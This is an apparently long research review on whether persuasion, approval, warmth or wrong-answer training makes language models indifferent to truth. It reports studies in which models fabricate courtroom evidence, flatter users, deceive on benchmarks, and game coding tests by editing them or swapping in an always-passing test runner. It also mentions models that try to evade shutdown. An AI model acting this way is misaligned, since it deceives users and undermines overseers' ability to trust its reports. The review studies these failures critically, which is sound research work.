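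The outside tests also counted kinds of misleading language and did not measure whether the models' claims had stopped following their beliefs. Liang and colleagues did compute the Bullshit Index on BullshitEval for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, which had not had the shop training, and got 0.952 and 0.987. But they used only scenarios with an unwelcome fact to disclose. If a model correctly believes nearly all of those facts, its beliefs hardly vary, and correlations with them tend to be unstable or low. So an index close to 1 doesn't necessarily mean that the model makes claims without regard to what it believes.

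### From the courtroom to houses and nutrition

Wei and colleagues used 1,221 criminal cases heard at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913, whose written records make invented facts easier to detect. One language model plays the prosecutor and sees a numbered list of evidence. Another plays the judge and learns about the evidence only from the prosecutor. The prosecutor argues for three rounds, and after each one the judge gives a probability that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor's reward is the judge's final probability minus the starting one, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

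The prosecutor is told to be honest about what it presents, but the reward doesn't enforce this. The judge is told that any evidence the prosecutor reveals is true. An invented exhibit can therefore persuade the judge as well as a real one, and the judge is in as poor a position to object as a customer who can't see the feature table. Bottman and Oblomkov's work on bluffing gives reason to expect trouble under such a reward.

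Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B as prosecutors for 100 steps, and tested them before and after training on 100 new cases. The judge in these tests was stubborn and initially put the probability of guilt at 10 percent. Before training, Qwen3-4B raised that probability by 49 percentage points on average, and Qwen3-8B by 37. After training, both raised it by 86 points, to near certainty.

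Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag, the trained 4-billion-parameter prosecutor cited a handwritten note that was not in the evidence, along with surveillance video from a public house, although the latest trial in the collection dates from 1913. The model also invented more when the judge was harder to convince. By the end of training, 73 percent of games with a neutral judge, who started at 50 percent, contained a fabrication, compared with nearly all games with the stubborn judge.

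The reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest ways of winning, so training could strengthen whichever was easiest to find. In 8,800 games played with varied instructions, Wei and colleagues measured how strongly each of 42 persuasion strategies was associated with the judge's final belief, after adjusting for the case, the model and the instructions. Misrepresenting evidence, inventing it and telling the judge what to believe were among the strategies most strongly associated with success, but logical argument was also associated with success.

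To test transfer, the researchers put the courtroom models into two conversations they had not trained on. In one, a seller who knows the truth about five features of a house, such as whether it has a garage, tries to get a buyer to view it. In the other, a nutritionist tries to persuade a patient to take steps to improve their energy, using five claims about food, drink and exercise, some of them false. Both models fabricated substantially more than before their courtroom training, and the 8-billion-parameter model's fabrications more than doubled.

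The habit of inventing evidence had therefore spread from criminal trials to houses and diets, subjects that have little in common with them. The increase was proportionally smaller than the roughly sixfold one in the trials. However, the new tasks had the same structure as the old one, in that the model had privileged information and had to persuade a listener who didn't necessarily share its goal. A narrow rule such as "when persuading, invent support" would explain the result without any change in how the models answer a plain question. The nutrition test was also small, with 28 games built from the same five claims.

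Wei and colleagues had something close to a matched control. They trained more models on the same court cases with the same method, but subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy used, from a list of 11 that includes false information, misrepresentation and threats. These models used far fewer misaligned strategies on the house and nutrition tasks than models trained without the penalty. So whether courtroom training produces the problem depends on what it rewards. The comparison isn't exact, because the penalized models trained for 200 steps and the others for 100.

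The judge model that counted the strategies was more dependable than the one in the shopping study. Human reviewers agreed with 95 percent of its verdicts on 30 games. But they saw the verdicts before assessing them, which makes agreement easier, and the games came from untrained and penalized models, so the check left out the models that fabricated most. The same language model also served as both courtroom judge and auditor, though prosecutors showed similar trade-offs between persuasion and misconduct when Wei and colleagues used a different model as the courtroom judge.

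### Whether the model still knows

Liang and colleagues found that a model could still identify the truth but reported it less often. Wei and colleagues, however, found that models from later in training accepted more fabricated claims as true when given the same set of claims. They had collected 100 fabricated claims from each of three stages of training and asked models from each stage whether the claims were true facts about the case. All the models made more mistakes when the question came in the middle of the prosecutor's argument than when it came on its own.

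Training also made the prosecutor's fabrications more blatant, even as it made the prosecutor worse at recognizing fabrications in general. A model from any given stage detected fabrications from the end of training more easily than those from the beginning.

Wei and colleagues call the behavior deception if the prosecutor mentions a handwritten note that it knows did not exist, and hallucination, which is closer to honest error, if it has come to accept the note as part of the record. They conclude that both occur.

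Even the hallucinations were not entirely honest mistakes, though. Training rewarded the prosecutor for producing a persuasive exhibit, and its later judgment came to agree with that exhibit. Bottman and Oblomkov saw a milder version of this in their collapsed models, whose internal representations had moved part of the way toward the answers they were bluffing. A model may start out indifferent to the truth and come to believe its own claims.

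Another explanation is that the models became more inclined to answer "true" without losing any knowledge. Every claim in this test was fabricated, so that bias alone would make a model look worse at spotting fabrications. Including genuine evidence in the test would have distinguished the two explanations. Such a bias would not be surprising, since the training rewarded models for confident assertions.

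The results may also differ from the shopping study's because the tasks differ. Checking one feature of one product is easy, and a model could still do it after considerable damage. It is harder to decide whether a claim appears anywhere in a long list of testimony after writing several hundred words of argument. Smolin and Wilder found that small models are less consistent in their beliefs to begin with, so their answers to the harder question may be easier to disturb.

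Reversing the decline did not fix the behavior. Wei and colleagues added a second training goal, in which the prosecutor had to tell fabricated claims from genuine evidence. They included real evidence that had been reworded or had one detail changed, so that the models could not rely on length or style. The models became nearly perfect at identifying fabrications, but they used almost the same number of misaligned strategies per game as they did without this extra training.

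The penalty had the opposite effect. It cut the number of misaligned strategies by more than half but did not significantly improve the models' ability to detect fabrications. Recognizing a falsehood and refraining from using it were largely separate skills. This is some of the clearest evidence of truth-indifference in any of these experiments, because models that learned to detect fabrications hardly changed their behavior. However, the comparison counts all 11 misaligned strategies together, so a rise in other strategies could hide a fall in fabrication.

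In some runs, the prompt defined all 42 strategies and strictly forbade the 11 misaligned ones. This reduced their use at first, but the models returned to them as training went on. In some cases, a model correctly identified the prohibited strategies in its written reasoning, then used them in its argument to the judge.

### How reliably persuasion training produces falsehood

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) gives evidence on how often rewarding persuasion makes a model indifferent to truth, which is a separate question from how far that indifference spreads. El and Zou trained two models with 8 billion parameters to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. The model wrote two versions of each, and 20 simulated customers, voters or readers chose between them. One training method had the model imitate the version that most of the audience preferred. The other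 also had it predict what the audience thought. The prompts included an instruction to stay truthful.

The table shows the percentage of messages that a judge model, GPT-4o, flagged as misrepresentation or disinformation.

| Task | Model | Before training | After imitating preferred messages | After also predicting the audience's thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
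| Sales | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| Elections | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| Social media | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

El and Zou emphasize relative changes, which can make small increases sound dramatic. The largest, a 188.6 percent increase in disinformation on social media, is a rise of about 3 percentage points, from 1.66 to 4.79 percent of posts. The 57 percent increase in misrepresentation by the Qwen sales model is about five more misleading pitches in a test set of 1,024. People checked only 20 of GPT-4o's verdicts for each kind of problem. That is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of a few percent, which is as high as many of the rates in the table.

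The Llama model's social media posts became more popular and less often false. This result fits the claim that the effect of rewarding approval depends on whether falsehood wins over a particular audience. It counts against the stronger claim that rewarding approval inevitably produces falsehood. When El and Zou described the simulated audience using demographic facts such as age and income instead of biographies, misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18 percent on average, but disinformation in elections did not rise on average.

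These increases are much smaller than those in the shopping study, possibly because the tasks differ. Customers in Liang and colleagues' study asked about a specific feature, so every reply had to claim it, deny it or dodge the question. El and Zou's models could choose what to mention, and could make a pitch more attractive by leaving out weaknesses without inventing anything. Their training was also lighter, with one pass through the data. El and Zou tested each model only on new items from its own task, with new products for the sales model, new candidates for the election model and new articles for the social media model. They did not test whether a sales model would also distort the news.

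A model trained with a simulated audience may learn to exploit the quirks of the models playing that audience. El and Zou checked this for one sales model by asking people to choose between product descriptions it wrote before and after training. People preferred the trained model's description in 56 percent of 925 comparisons, so some of what the model had learned also worked on humans.

A much larger experiment with people comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Further training made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and prompting up to 27 percent. Where these methods increased persuasion, they consistently reduced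 accuracy.

This is strong evidence that the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy is not limited to small models or simulated listeners, but it is weaker evidence about indifference. Greenberg writes in *AI Accuracy Drops When It Gets More Persuasive* that models pressed to supply a lot of information may run out of reliable material, and that it remains unclear whether they made up the inaccurate claims or repeated them from poor sources, which could be honest error.

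Telling a model to pack its argument with facts makes it less accurate without changing its weights, and its accuracy presumably returns to normal in the next conversation. Training with a persuasion reward may partly teach a model to behave as though it always had that instruction. The experiment measured accuracy only in political persuasion, so it can't show whether the models given extra training became less accurate about anything else.

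### Warmth and ordinary questions

Neither the shopping study nor the courtroom study tested its trained models on everyday factual questions that involved no selling or persuasion. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) did so in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, but they trained their models by imitation rather than with a reward. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer tone, and fine-tuned five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

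The researchers told GPT-4o to add empathy, reassurance and a sense of closeness to the replies while preserving all factual details. These instructions appear in an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025). The researchers also checked a sample of 50 warm replies against the originals. If the rewriting worked as intended, the training did not teach the models any new falsehoods.

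The warm models nevertheless made more mistakes, with error rates rising by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on prompts about conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on general trivia. The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 percent. When a user asked whether vegetarian foods from shops commonly contain hidden meat, a warm 70-billion-parameter model wrote that it was glad the user had raised the topic and that many of them sometimes do.

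The warm models made more mistakes when agreement would have been comforting. On plain questions, their error rate was on average about 7 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, nearly 12 when the user expressed sadness, and about 5 when the user expressed deference to the model. A loss of factual knowledge alone would not explain why the gap grew when the user expressed sadness.

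This study also has the control that the shopping study lacks. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models were about as accurate as the originals, and more accurate in some conditions, so fine-tuning on these conversations doesn't reduce accuracy by itself. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of replies may differ in more than warmth, but the drop in accuracy must come from something found only in the warm replies.

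Unlike in the other experiments, the effect here spread from one kind of behavior to another, with training changing the models' tone and their accuracy changing as well. The test questions were fairly close in topic to the training conversations, which covered many subjects and included factual questions. The result supports the idea that habits can be linked, as one would expect if a model learns to portray a reassuring friend who avoids unwelcome truths. It doesn't show that training a model to sell phones makes it worse at medicine. Putting the same medical questions to the shopping assistant or the prosecutor would test that more directly.

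Ibrahim and colleagues also didn't measure what the warm models took to be true. They counted wrong answers, which could reflect lost knowledge or a failure to use it. The models' scores on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and on school mathematics were almost unchanged, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. So most of the models had kept their general knowledge, although these tests used different questions from the ones they got wrong. Prompting models to be warm, without training them to be, also lowered their accuracy, though less strongly and less consistently. Since a prompt can't erase anything a model has learned, at least some of the mistakes probably came from models that could have given the right answer.

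## Experiments that train on wrong answers or cheating

Other experiments train a model on wrong answers, or reward it for cheating, and then question it about unrelated subjects, with no customers or judges involved. Most have the matched control that the shopping study lacked. But they may teach something closer to lying than to truth-indifference. If a model knows the right answer and learns to give a wrong one, its claims still depend on what it takes to be true.

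### Insecure code and the security course

Emergent misalignment got its name from a 2025 paper by Betley, Tan and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The model then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it recommended violence as a way to get money quickly and argued for wiping out humanity. Copies trained on secure code did not do this.

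In another control, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code to use in a computer security class. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. Both models had learned to write the same code, so the code alone can't explain the difference. The new requests meant that the assistant was no longer misleading anyone. This fits Marks and colleagues' view that a model treats its training examples as evidence about the assistant's character. It also suggests that false statements in training data do less harm when the context makes them honest.

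*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that some common remedies for misalignment only hide it. The resulting models pass the standard tests but misbehave when a prompt contains certain cues.

The size of the effect also depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues found 20 percent of answers misaligned on eight questions they picked afterwards as interesting, but only 6 percent on 48 questions they fixed in advance. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the GPT-4o experiment with more tests, deception rose most, by 23.1 percentage points. Untruthful answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, rose by 19.5 points, and general misalignment by 13.4. They take this as a hint that the model treats writing flawed code without saying so as a kind of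 deception.

### Wrong advice, by imitation and by reward

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment from code to advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers.

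They tested the copies with 44 prompts on other topics and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Training on wrong advice in any of the eight fields produced broad misalignment, while training on correct advice produced none. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

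Training on subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than training on obviously wrong advice. The scoring may partly explain this, because models trained on obviously wrong answers gave more absurd replies, which the researchers classed as incoherent. Still, the finding matters here because human raters are most likely to reward subtle errors by mistake.

Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning. They trained o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, on questions from four of their domains, rewarding some versions for inaccurate answers and others for accurate ones. The versions rewarded for inaccuracy became increasingly misaligned as training went on. They also became less coherent, so the researchers tested them at the latest point in training when they were still incoherent less than 5 percent of the time.

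This rules out one explanation that would have made the earlier results less significant. The wrong answers used for fine-tuning came from a model that had been told to be wrong, so their wording might have carried traces of that instruction, which the new model could have copied. A reward is only a number attached to each answer and carries far less information, but training with it still changed the model broadly.

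However, the reward was unusual because it favored falsehood itself. A model rewarded for inaccuracy has to keep track of what is true in order to avoid saying it, whereas a model rewarded for satisfying customers can ignore whether its statements are true.

A model can become misaligned even when only some of its training answers are wrong. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and subtly wrong health advice, keeping the total at 6,000 examples, and found that 25 percent wrong was enough to cause some misalignment. For code, the figure was 75 percent. They warn that neither figure is a safe lower limit.

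Flawed data written by people had much weaker effects. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on datasets that included real functions with security holes and people's poor answers to mathematics questions. The flawed data produced slightly more misalignment on average than sound human data, but not consistently. After they excluded model versions that had become too incoherent, misalignment was below 1 percent for every dataset.

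Even harmless human data could cause odd behavior. After training on ordinary Python functions, one model advised a user to keep a neighbor off the lawn by urinating on it every morning. When GPT-4o lightly reworded four of the human datasets, models trained on the new versions were more coherent and less misaligned. So some of the odd behavior probably came from training on text unlike the model's own writing, not from the mistakes in that text. Ordinary human mistakes may also be poor evidence of a dishonest character, since most are honest.

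### Cheating on code tests

This paper's most relevant result on truth-indifference is in an appendix about reward hacking, which means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is calculated. Programming tasks often come with automatic tests, which a model can pass without solving the task if it changes the tests, skips them or writes the expected outputs into its program. This resembles the bluffing that Bottman and Oblomkov studied, because the work only has to look successful.

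Wang and colleagues studied two such models. One was a copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of cheating. The other, from the o3-mini family, learned to cheat during reinforcement learning because its grader did not detect when the model altered the tests. By the end of training, this model cheated about 80 percent of the time. Each model had a matched control. The o3-mini model's control was trained on the same kinds of task with a stricter grader and almost never tried to cheat.

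Both cheating models scored 0 percent on the general misalignment test. A developer who relied on that test would have concluded that the cheating had stayed local. The researchers then tried three other tests:

- questions that the model could answer only with a tool it didn't have, to see whether it would confidently give an answer anyway
- questions about events after its training data ended, to see whether it would invent facts
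- situations in which it could improve its performance by removing a safety check

The cheating GPT-4o did substantially worse than its control on missing tools, safety checks and invented facts. The cheating o3-mini did worse than its control on the first two, but not on invented facts. During training, the cheating o3-mini became more likely to answer the missing-tool questions confidently, while its control became less likely to, so part of the final gap on those questions comes from the control improving.

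A model that learns to pass tests without doing the work, and then reports a result it had no way to get, seems to have learned something general about appearing successful. It was never rewarded for false statements about tools. This is among the best evidence that truth-indifference can spread, because there was a matched control and the new behavior differs in kind from the trained one. But the evidence comes from only two models, and the tests didn't measure belief separately. A model might believe it has a tool that it lacks, although that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

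Other studies of reward hacking have mostly looked for hostility, sabotage and similar behavior, with mixed results. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of gaming the scoring of harmless tasks. The models then encouraged users to poison their husbands and tried to evade shutdown. Researchers at Anthropic also found strong and consistent misalignment in models that learned to cheat in the company's coding environments. Black and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute repeated that experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They found consistent cheating but inconsistent misalignment.

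Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found almost no broader misalignment in models that learned to cheat on coding tasks. They trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on varied tasks that could be gamed in many ways. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so, and in some tasks it replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also cheated more on new tasks, mainly ones that resembled their training. But their scores on six tests for behavior such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious users stayed around zero, and an automated audit of GPT-OSS found no systematic difference from the untrained model. This held even when the models cheated despite a training prompt that called cheating profoundly unsafe.

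The same two models do become broadly misaligned when fine-tuned on insecure code, so they aren't immune to this kind of generalization. Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that their models learned a set of tricks instead of a new character. They also note that the Anthropic researchers first trained their model on documents describing the cheats, which may have taught it to treat cheating as a single trait that goes with malice. That would explain the different results, though Yudelson and Ivanov allow that their own training may have been too weak. Their audit is evidence against any very broad change in GPT-OSS, but none of its six behavioral tests resembled the missing-tool questions that had exposed the problem in the OpenAI models.

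### Measuring dishonesty itself

In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested honesty directly. They fine-tuned three open models on code, mathematics or medical answers, using a sound, a subtly wrong and a severely wrong version of each dataset. They then ran parts of MASK, which compares a model's statements under pressure with its answers to neutral questions, and DeceptionBench, which also checks whether the model's final answer contradicts its written reasoning.

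Llama-3.1-8B had a deception rate of 26.94 percent on DeceptionBench before any of this training. The table gives its rates afterwards.

| Subject of the training data | Sound answers | Subtly wrong | Severely wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 24.67 | 31.61 | 26.79 |
| Mathematics | 24.00 | 24.29 | 31.07 |
| Medicine | 22.16 | 29.38 | 34.46 |

The medical row shows why a matched control matters. Training on severely wrong answers made the model 7.5 points more deceptive than the untrained model, but training on sound medical answers, the matched control, made it 4.8 points less deceptive. The effect of the wrong content is the difference between the two trained models, 12.3 points. Comparing the model trained on wrong answers only with the untrained model would have missed more than a third of that effect.

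A before-and-after comparison can also overstate the harm from bad training data. On MASK's cases about statistics, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score fell from 50 to 6.25 after training on severely insecure code, but it also fell to 12.5 after training on sound code. Most of the drop therefore came from fine-tuning on code, whatever its quality. The shopping study's results outside the shop could likewise come from fine-tuning itself.

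DeceptionBench has 180 items, so chance alone can easily move one of these rates by 3 or 4 points. The 12-point difference in medicine is probably real, but the 2-point difference between sound and severely insecure code may be due to chance. Subtly flawed code seems to have done more harm than severely insecure code.

The clearest MASK results came from cases where the prompt gives the model private facts and a reason to hide them. On these, Llama's honesty score was 56.9 after training on correct mathematics and 34.3 after training on wrong mathematics. For medicine, the scores were 55.1 and 38.0. The effects were larger for finance and law, where the scores of all three models fell steeply. Llama scored 11.7 after training on severely wrong legal answers, compared with 52.6 for its control. Training on wrong answers in any of the four subjects made Llama more likely to contradict a fact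 in its prompt, which is similar to what the shopping assistant did with its table.

Hu and colleagues also asked unanswerable questions, and found that models trained on wrong answers became much less likely to admit that they didn't know. In their experiments with mixed data, scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding stayed about the same, so a general loss of ability probably doesn't explain the dishonesty there.

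In some tests, however, models were more honest after training on wrong answers or insecure code. On MASK's disinformation cases, Qwen3-32B scored 75.2 after training on sound medical answers and a perfect 100 after training on severely wrong ones. Training on wrong mathematics raised the score from 36.8 to 88. Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.3 for honesty about private facts after training on insecure code, compared with 43.1 after training on sound code.

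Training on bad medical advice is unlikely to have made a model incapable of writing disinformation. MASK doesn't count evasive or inconsistent answers as lies, so a model that had become vague or erratic could score as honest. This might explain the high scores, but the results don't confirm it. Either way, the scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that honesty is a single trait that training on wrong answers weakens everywhere at once.

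### Small doses and biased users

Developers rarely train a model only on wrong answers, so Hu and colleagues added small amounts of wrong medical advice to 10,000 ordinary instruction-following examples. When wrong answers made up 1 percent of the data, or about 100 examples, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score on private facts was 25 percent lower than the original model's and more than 30 percent lower than that of a control trained on only the ordinary data.

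The result for Llama depends on the baseline. Its score was 47.8 before training, 62.8 after training on ordinary data alone, and 50.4 when 1 percent of the answers were wrong. Hu and colleagues describe this as a decline of 8 percent, but by their detailed scores the model became slightly more honest than it was before training. The hundred wrong answers cancelled most of the improvement expected from the ordinary data.

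Training on more wrong answers often didn't raise deception rates on DeceptionBench, though it should have if wrong answers steadily made models less honest. The table gives the rates for two sets of ordinary data, Alpaca and Dolly.

| Wrong medical answers added | Llama with Alpaca | Qwen with Alpaca | Qwen with Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 25.7 | 18.9 | 25.2 |
| 2% | – | 22.8 | 24.6 |
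| 5% | 21.1 | 25.0 | 21.5 |
| 10% | 26.0 | 26.1 | 22.9 |
| 20% | 23.5 | 26.3 | 25.4 |
| 30% | 30.6 | – | 19.2 |
| 50% | 26.7 | – | 25.4 |

Only Qwen with ordinary examples from Alpaca shows the expected steady rise in deception. The same model trained on the same kind of wrong answers shows no trend when the ordinary examples come from Dolly. Llama is less deceptive with 5 percent wrong answers than with none, and with 50 percent than with 30. Much of this variation could be chance, but then the rises that Hu and colleagues emphasize could be partly chance too. The 1 percent figure comes from one model and one measure, so it is a poor basis for a general threshold.

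Their last experiment is closer to rewarding a model for approval. Llama played a therapist in thousands of conversations with simulated users, who then rated how satisfied they were. Some users were "biased", meaning they had harmful wishes, such as a recovering alcoholic's wish to start binge drinking again. Hu and colleagues trained the model on the highest-rated conversations and varied the share of biased users.

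After training with no biased users, the model's deception rate was 27.9 percent. The rate was 30.5 percent when 10 percent of users were biased, 28.8 percent when 20 percent were, 33.5 percent when half were and 36.5 percent when all were. Hu and colleagues stress that 10 percent biased users is enough to make the model more deceptive, but a rise of 2.6 points over the control is too small to distinguish from chance on a test of this size. The rise of 8.6 points when all users were biased is more convincing. It suggests that learning to please people who want bad advice about their own lives can make a model somewhat more deceptive in settings unrelated to therapy.

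### How robust the spread is

The effect in GPT-4o doesn't appear in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, with two runs each. Only two models, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, showed significantly more misalignment after the insecure code in both runs. Three others showed it in only one run.

Hu and colleagues' models were far smaller but still became less honest on several tests. Honesty may be easier to disturb than general good behavior, but the two studies also used different training data and settings, so comparing them can't establish this.

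Schreiber and Goldstein also saved versions of each model during training. On average, a model had learned 93 percent of the insecure coding skill before any misalignment appeared, so stopping early often produced a model with the narrow habit but not the broad one. After medical training, stopping early prevented a spread to general untruthfulness in 67 percent of cases. This is some evidence for the local account, at least as a stage that models pass through. It also means that two experiments with the same data can produce different results because one trained for longer.

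Models can show low rates of misalignment without being trained on wrong answers. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, fine-tuned models on harmless data expressing unusual tastes. After training on one dataset about aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9 percent) counted as misaligned, as did 4.5 percent after training on a scatological dataset. Another group had reported 4.0 percent after training on insecure code. A rate of a few percent is therefore weak evidence that falsehood or malice in the training data caused the misalignment, unless a closely matched control stays near zero.

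*An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026) shows how easily such a control can go wrong. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment and even make the model harder to misalign again.

But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the apparent immunity disappeared when the researchers made the lengths similar. They saw similar trends with bad medical advice. They also did not find the abrupt change in the model's weights that earlier work had linked to the start of misalignment. They conclude that the phenomenon is brittle and depends heavily on surface features of the data.

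That conclusion weakens claims about how easily misalignment can be reversed and how long a correction lasts. It does much less to weaken the claim that wrong answers can cause broad changes, an effect the researchers reproduced. When the two sets of answers were similar in length, the model's behavior still changed depending on which set it was learning from, so length can't be the whole explanation. The experiments used one model and mainly one dataset, and tested the model on the eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked, none of which measures honesty. In studies of truth-indifference, sound and unsound answers should match in length and style as well as in topic.

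### Malice and indifference

Most of these experiments measure malice by asking a judge model whether a reply is hostile, illegal or contrary to human values. A model that is indifferent to truth can pass this test. For example, a shopping assistant that says every phone is waterproof isn't malicious, and it would probably give a pleasant answer if asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured how much such tests miss. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and scored eight kinds of bad behavior separately, including deception, hallucination and sycophancy. They excluded test questions from the same field as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a matched control on sound answers, and the controls' behavior hardly changed.

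They express each change as a share of the room that was left for the model to get worse:

shift = (rate after training − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 60 percent of cases before training and 72 percent after, the shift is the 12-point rise divided by the 40 points it could have risen, or 0.3. Deception was already common before training, at 46 to 70 percent, so a large shift can mean a fairly modest rise in the deception rate.

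Eight models trained on one dataset of wrong mathematics scored an average of 0.00 on the eight standard questions, but their average deception score shifted by 0.31. Across all the models and datasets, the standard score predicted the average amount of bad behavior quite well. It accounted for 79 percent of the variation in hostility toward humans. Among behaviors related to truthfulness, it accounted for 77 percent of the variation in hallucination, but only 43 percent in sycophancy and 28 percent in deception.

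The study also trained models on sycophantic answers and on hallucinated ones, both of which are closer to truth-indifference than insecure code is. Excluding the behavior each dataset taught directly, the sycophantic answers shifted other behaviors by an average of 0.33 and the hallucinated answers by 0.31, more than twice the shift from incorrect financial advice. Yet on the standard questions, the financial advice scored 0.18, slightly worse than the sycophantic answers at 0.17 and much worse than the hallucinated ones at 0.08. These results suggest that sycophancy and hallucination spread to other behaviors at least as readily as bad advice does, and that the standard questions understate this spread because they test for malice.

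The different forms of dishonesty didn't always move together. The table gives average shifts over the 13 datasets for four of the models.

| Model | Deception | Hallucination | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.641 | 0.730 | 0.438 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.583 | 0.271 | 0.005 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.425 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.000 |

Gemma-4-31B became much more deceptive without hallucinating or flattering more, which suggests that these habits are partly separate. Ministral got worse on all three, but it also lost nearly 7 points on tests of ability, so some of its wrong answers may come from lost ability rather than dishonesty. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, possibly because the fine-tuning method reached fewer parts of its unusual architecture. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once and used judge models to score the results.

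A rise in deception is more relevant to the question than a rise in malice, but it still doesn't measure indifference to the truth. Domingues and colleagues compared answers with a reference, and that method, like MASK, can't distinguish a model that lies deliberately from one that ignores the truth. Wang and colleagues' missing-tool questions come closer to measuring indifference, because a model that gives a confident exchange rate without having looked it up may have no belief about the rate that its answer could match or contradict.

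## Whether the model must know the answer is false

A model that learns to give a wrong answer may know the right one, come to believe the wrong one, or have no view. The experiments on bad advice and insecure code mostly didn't separate these cases. The distinction matters for truth-indifference because a model that makes unsupported claims often has no firm belief to contradict. If bad behavior spreads only when training makes a model say what it believes is false, rewarding unsupported claims may do less damage to its behavior in other domains than the earlier results suggest.

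The results of two sets of experiments from 2026 seem to conflict on whether the model must know the answer is false. In one, training on harmless wrong answers made a model broadly misaligned, and the effect was larger the less the model believed the answers. In the other, training on wrong answers had almost the same effect as training on right ones.

### Five levels of wrongness

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues wanted training data that was false but harmless, so that a model could not become misaligned by copying harmful advice. They chose school mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They told a model to answer each question wrongly, then to rewrite its answer three times, making it more wrong each time. GPT-4.1-mini scored every version for wrongness from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted the versions into five levels.

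| Level | "Where would you go to see the Eiffel Tower?" | A mathematics problem whose answer is 108 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Madrid | Correct working, then a final answer of 110 |
| 3 | London | A misread quantity, giving 324 |
| 5 | Floating in the Gulf of Mexico | Several misread quantities, giving 240 |

The level reflects how badly the reasoning fails, so 240 can rank as more wrong than 324. The scale is rougher for trivia, where it is hard to see why London is a worse answer than Madrid.

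The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of the open model Qwen3.6-27B on each level in each subject, and trained matched controls on correct answers. In mathematics, each level had about 1,700 questions. Before training, they removed the instruction to answer wrongly, so the model saw only ordinary questions followed by confident wrong answers.

The researchers measured the model's belief in two ways. They recorded how much probability it put on the true answer and on wrong answers from each level of wrongness in multiple-choice questions, and they used a truth probe on its activations. Before fine-tuning, both measures showed that the more wrong an answer was, the more easily the model distinguished it from the truth.

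The model gave misaligned answers to 4 percent of unrelated questions after training on the mildest errors in mathematics, and to over 60 percent after training on the worst, with little loss of general ability. In all four subjects, the less the original model believed the training answers, the worse it behaved afterwards. The correlation was stronger than 0.8 on Betley and colleagues' original questions and stronger than 0.7 on a second set from the UK AI Security Institute. Each correlation rests on only about five fine-tuned models, but the pattern held in every subject, and the researchers also found it in a smaller Qwen model and in Gemma-4-31B.

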